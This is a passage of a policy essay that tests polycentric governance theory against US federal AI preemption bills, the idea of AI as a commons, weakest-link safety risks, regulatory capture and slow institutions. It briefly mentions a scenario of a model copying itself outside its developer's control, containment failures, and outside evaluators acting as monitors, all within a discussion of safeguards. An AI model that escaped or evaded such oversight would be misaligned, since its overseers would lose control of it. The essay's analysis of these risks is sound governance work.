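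Thierer's argument has some support in the Ostroms' work. One of Vincent Ostrom's conditions was that a government's boundaries should match the area affected by what it supplies, and California's rules can affect Texans, who have no vote there. The argument also weakens the premise about learning from parallel rules, at least for rules on how companies build and test models. It has less force against rules on how AI is used, since schools in Ohio and Utah can follow different policies at the same time. Thierer's division between what Congress should take over and what states should keep roughly follows this distinction between development and use.

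However, the harm from a dangerous model can cross state borders as easily as the cost of a regulation can. Matching the regulator's boundaries to the problem would then require a national rule strong enough to deal with that harm. Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues reasoned this way about drifting smoke, but they did not suggest forbidding a city to control its own smoke in the meantime. A moratorium on state AI rules would place a very similar restriction on states.

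Thierer has supported light regulation more consistently than polycentric governance. In 2023 he preferred soft law to a global regulator, and in 2025 he asked Congress to stop states from imposing strict rules on AI developers while it considered "light-touch" federal ones.

Other supporters of preemption want the federal rules to be strict. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, by David Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, calls in The Regulatory Review for binding federal safety standards and says voluntary ones are not enough. Beier regards state safety laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, which covers large AI systems, as a good temporary measure that a similar federal law could replace. States would keep control of data centres, because their utility commissions have decades of experience with electricity and water. They would also keep negligence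 and fraud law. Beier's plan assigns each task to the scale that suits it, which is consistent with the findings on police patrols and crime laboratories.

### A central regulator among other authorities

A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July and proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

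By 4 December there were three major proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Congress had passed none of them.

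The AI company Anthropic had circulated a different draft, which the news outlet Politico published in October. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough".

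| Proposal | Who would test models | Power to block a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model | Stronger laws stay in force |
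| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous | Stronger laws stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft, as leaked | Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay | The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some laws |

The Ostroms' theory allows for a central regulator but rules out a single office with the final say over everything. Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues accepted that a metropolitan government suits harbours and airports, and West Basin needed both a state court and the state legislature. A federal AI regulator can therefore belong to a polycentric system if other bodies keep their own authority and there is somewhere to take disputes between them. All three December proposals could meet both conditions, since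 states would keep the power to make stricter laws and courts could settle conflicts. Even the MONITOR Act, which requires a federal licence for each advanced model, could meet them.

Anthropic's draft is harder to classify. It divides the power to stop a model between the Commerce Department and a court, which closely fits Vincent Ostrom's idea of giving several offices limited shares of power. But it would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, so nobody else could step in if the department overlooked a danger or a company captured it. Critics objected mainly to how hard it would be to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it already was.

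Leaving stronger state laws in force helps if the federal regulator approves a dangerous model, because a stricter state may still catch the problem. It doesn't help if the regulator blocks a harmless model, since no state can overrule that decision and the developer has to persuade the regulator, a court or Congress. Thierer's objection about large states also remains, because a company that sells nationwide still has to satisfy the strictest of them. Whether people accept these drawbacks depends on whether they worry more about missed dangers or, like Thierer, about needless delay. The Ostroms' theory cannot settle that disagreement, because it doesn't establish how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

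Timing is another reason to leave state laws in place. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Laws such as California's could continue to apply during the delay. If a federal act had the same delay but overrode state laws as soon as it passed, developers would have fewer obligations during those 18 months than they had before.

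## Do the conditions behind Ostrom's findings hold for advanced AI?

The fishers and farmers in Elinor Ostrom's successful cases shared a resource they could use up. They suffered when they overused it, and they usually survived their mistakes. None of these conditions clearly holds for frontier AI. A few AI companies also hold far more power than any of those fishers or farmers did, and their products change within months. These differences seriously weaken some arguments for polycentric AI governance but barely affect others.

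### What is the shared resource?

Whether AI is a commons depends on which part of AI is meant. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Garrido-Merchán argues that communities can govern each layer as a commons, and uses Ostrom's design principles to classify attempts to do so. Safety from catastrophe is not one of the layers. The main candidates fall in the Ostroms' own table of goods as follows.

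| | Hard to exclude people? | Does my use leave less for you? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images on the open web, used as training data | Mostly | No, copying leaves the original intact | Public good |
| Computing power | No | Yes, a chip busy with one job can't do another | Private good |
| Model weights that a company keeps secret | No, it can sell access | Very little | Toll good |
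| Model weights that anyone can download | Yes | No | Public good |
| Safety from catastrophe | Yes | No | Public good |

None of these is clearly a common-pool resource. Garrido-Merchán reaches a different answer using a broader criterion from later work by Hess and Ostrom on knowledge as a commons. Copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but the labour of checking, documenting and hosting it is scarce. Somebody must therefore pay for upkeep, but the same is true of a lighthouse, a standard example of a public good. Garrido-Merchán's case is stronger for benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare AI models. If a company trains its model on the answers, the benchmark becomes less useful to everyone.

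Training data can arguably be treated as a commons too. Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, argue that AI companies use articles without paying for them, which leaves publishers with less reason to produce good ones. This use doesn't deplete the existing articles, but it may reduce the supply of new ones, much as overfishing reduces next year's catch. Rules about who may take what, and what they owe in return, therefore make sense. Makridis and Ammons would still keep government supervision as a backup for major harms to third parties.

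Safety from catastrophe is a different kind of problem. One person's benefit from it leaves no less for others, so the difficulty is getting people to provide it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures while the benefits spread to everyone, so each company or country is tempted to leave the work to others. Limits on how much each user may take, which were central in West Basin, have no obvious counterpart here.

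Defenders of polycentric governance can reply that the idea never depended on a commons, because it began with police patrols and other public services. This defends Vincent Ostrom's claim well, but it doesn't justify citing fisheries and irrigation canals as evidence about catastrophic risk, because the design principles came from studies of common-pool resources and reviewers have tested them only on such resources.

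Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that a state may gain so much from a public good that it pays for the good whatever others do. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group. The United States, for instance, might test its own companies' models thoroughly for its own protection and make other countries safer too. But this would depend on one or two powerful governments rather than on many overlapping ones, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also drive each other to race.

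### Harm to people outside the group

A West Basin producer that pumped too much could end up with salt in its own wells. An AI developer would also suffer in a disaster, but most of the harm could fall on people who had no part in making the rules.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, but developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues concluded that incentives are misaligned. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. These figures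 are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include either a loss of over $100 billion or more than a million deaths.

A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a developer's fear for itself is not enough. Two developers race to deploy a powerful system, and the winner takes a prize worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and goes safely with probability *π*. If it goes wrong, each developer loses *D*, including the one that held back. A developer that counts only its own losses deploys when

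*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

For the two developers together, deployment is worthwhile only when

*V* > (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the chance of safety is 90 per cent, the first threshold is about 22 and the second about 33. A developer would therefore deploy for a prize of 30, although the two developers would be better off on average if it waited. The model leaves out the effects on everyone else. If a disaster also caused the public a loss of 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 144 to justify the risk.

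This objection is very strong against letting AI companies govern themselves, but weaker against polycentric governance, because some decision centres can represent the people at risk. A court can make a developer pay damages, and a legislature can act for voters who own no AI company. West Basin's replenishment district also covered people the pumpers' agreement left out. But damages deter a company only up to what it can pay, which may be far less than the cost of a catastrophe. Foreigners are also hard to represent. People in Kenya have no vote over the rules for a Californian company, whether the state or federal government makes them. Only an international arrangement, or their own government's control over access to its market, would give them any say.

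### The least careful developer

Adding regulators may not help if safety depends on whoever is least careful. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the theory behind this objection in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which distinguished three ways that separate efforts, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, can combine into a public good of amount *X*.

- Total effort: *X* is the sum of all the efforts.
- Weakest link: *X* equals the smallest effort.
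- Best shot: *X* equals the largest effort.

Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives three examples. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, since a tonne cut in any country counts the same. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one country that still has the disease can reinfect the others. Inventing a vaccine needs only one successful team.

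AI safety includes best-shot, weakest-link and total-effort problems. Safety research is a best-shot good because a laboratory that discovers a better way to control models can publish it for everyone. Preventing the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one release may be enough. Elinor Ostrom's argument for acting on climate change before a global treaty relied on total effort, since every city's cuts help a little. That argument doesn't apply to a danger that any one developer can create.

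Hirshleifer's own conclusion is more favourable to dispersed governance than this objection suggests. He predicted that people would free-ride less on a weakest-link good than on other kinds of public good, because anyone who contributes too little also worsens the result for themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this prediction experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Free-riding should be worst on best-shot goods such as safety research.

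However, the weakest participant must care enough about the outcome and be able to do its part. When smallpox survived in only a few countries, each had good reason to eliminate it, but some lacked the means. Eradication was worth about 459 times what it cost, yet wealthy countries were slow to help, and the campaign nearly failed. An AI developer has the means but may lack the motive, because cutting corners while its rivals slow down to be careful may win it the market. The situation then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes an Anthropic proposal that would allow required safeguards to be lowered if another developer had crossed a capability threshold without them. Under such a rule, the least careful company can lower everyone's standards.

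Whether additional regulators make this better or worse depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve a model, 0.8 per cent of dangerous models get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the developer needs only one approval and picks the reviewer, at least 20 per cent get through, and more if it can find a laxer reviewer. If it can also try the next reviewer after each refusal, 49 per cent get through.

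Requiring every regulator's approval blocks more safe models. If each regulator wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe models, three independent regulators together reject 27 per cent. The safety gained by requiring every approval shrinks if the regulators all use the same tests, because they then tend to miss the same dangers. Polycentric governance can therefore be much safer or much less safe than a single regulator, depending on whether each regulator can block a release and whether they check in different ways.

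The risk of a containment failure also rises with the number of developers. If ten developers each contain a dangerous system with 95 per cent reliability, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure. Even with 99 per cent reliability, the chance of a failure is nearly 10 per cent. For a given level of reliability, the risk is the same whether one regulator enforces the standard or ten do.

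The objection also depends on dispersed regulators being laxer than a single one would be. If nine regulators hold their developers to 95 per cent and the tenth accepts 80 per cent, the chance of a failure rises from 40 to 50 per cent. But a single regulator can also be lax, and its mistake affects every developer. If it accepted 90 per cent from all ten, the chance of a failure would be 65 per cent.

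American states resemble the three reviewers who must all approve, at least for a company that sells one model nationwide and has to satisfy the strictest state. Countries are more like reviewers the developer can choose between, because a company could publish a model's weights from the country with the weakest rules and people anywhere could then copy them. The weakest-link objection is therefore much stronger against relying on separate national regulators than against letting states keep their own laws.

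Countries can put pressure on a country with lax rules without creating a world regulator. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, attributes part of the treaty's success to fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals it controlled. A country might lose far more by giving up a lead in frontier AI than by replacing those chemicals, and trade restrictions would come too late if a model had already caused a catastrophe.

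### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The argument that many decision centres can learn from one another depends on them surviving their mistakes. If a village's irrigation rule fails, the farmers lose part of a harvest and try another rule. Mengesha argues that people in nuclear safety, public health and other fields also learned to coordinate through decades of practice. With advanced AI, more severe harm and less time to respond could make learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible".

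Learning from other people's failures also requires them to report those failures. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out, China at first kept it secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. The international health rules then in force required countries to report only three diseases, and SARS was not one of them. An AI company that has a near miss may have similar reasons to keep it secret.

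Many mistakes with AI are still survivable. A hospital can withdraw a tool that misreads scans, and other hospitals can learn from the case. Trial and error is therefore still a good reason to let professions and local governments set different rules for using AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise says that overlapping authorities provide resilience and room for experiment, but that countries still need to coordinate on existential risks. Overlap can prevent a catastrophe only if a second authority can act before the damage is done.

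Mengesha proposes a way to learn before a disaster. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself outside its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would trigger a response and what they would do. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Nobody has yet shown that such a registry of plans would work for AI, and a company might not follow its plan under pressure. But the proposal would suit a polycentric system, because no participant has authority over all these fields and the registry would help participants take account of one another.

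The chance to experiment is therefore not a good argument for polycentric governance of the most dangerous models, because a mistake could be irreversible. A central regulator couldn't learn from a fatal mistake either, so irreversibility isn't an argument for central regulation. It strengthens the case for requiring more than one approval, since there may be no chance to correct a wrong decision.

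### Powerful companies and captured regulators

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other international agreements to compare a central global body with a fragmented system. One of their concerns was forum shopping. For example, developed countries resisted attempts to handle intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference and pushed it to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries.

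Powerful states usually gain most from forum shopping, and the United States led most of the successful cases. AI may make the imbalance worse, because a few countries and companies have most of the computing power and expertise. But weaker parties sometimes benefit too. For example, campaigners against landmines got a ban by taking the issue to a new forum after the existing one stalled. Cihon and colleagues concluded that forum shopping could help or harm AI governance.

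Concentration could also make AI easier to govern. According to Garrido-Merchán, computing power is easy to detect, measure and withhold, and a handful of firms control the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Governments with authority over those firms could therefore restrain developers in many other countries. That would partly solve the weakest-link problem, but it would give those governments great power over everyone else.

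The risk of regulatory capture doesn't clearly favour either polycentric or centralised governance. Companies that can afford to lobby many regulators may capture several of them, but a central body may be cheaper to influence because lobbyists have only one target. As an example of a central body being influenced, Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic.

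Outside evaluators, some of whom now work inside AI companies, may help with this. Several monitors with different methods should be harder to mislead than one, and those inside a company can see more than a distant regulator. But unlike the three reviewers in the example, they can report a danger without having the power to block a release. METR, a nonprofit, has evaluated models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might miss the same kind of danger in both. The monitors in Ostrom's successful cases also answered to the users of the resource, whereas the people a dangerous model could harm did not choose these evaluators and cannot replace them.

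### Slow institutions

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Larger groups can also take longer to agree. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in eight months. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues note in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. At that rate, it would double 22 times in the eleven years that Kyoto took.

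Cihon and colleagues add that a central body may be brittle. It can have difficulty adapting to problems outside its original mission, and if it fails, work on many issues is set back at once. They also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules discourage countries from joining and rules mild enough for everyone may achieve little. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval.

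National rules can be easy to undo too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 American order that required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the government, a requirement that disappeared after a change of administration. Similar laws in several states would not all have ended with a change of president, which is a practical argument for keeping more than one source of authority.

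But although many centres can start sooner than one, they may take just as long to resolve a conflict. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. One environmental treaty was worsening the problem another was meant to address, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a remedy. Separate trade agreements also took decades to merge into the WTO.

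Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, and whether they coordinated and filled gaps without being told to. In 2026 Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* still described global AI governance as increasingly fragmented. Chatham House reports that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance and is preventing forums for cooperation on shared risks from emerging. So far, the many centres are not organising themselves to deal with the gravest dangers. The same rivalry would also obstruct a global regulator, as Thierer argued.
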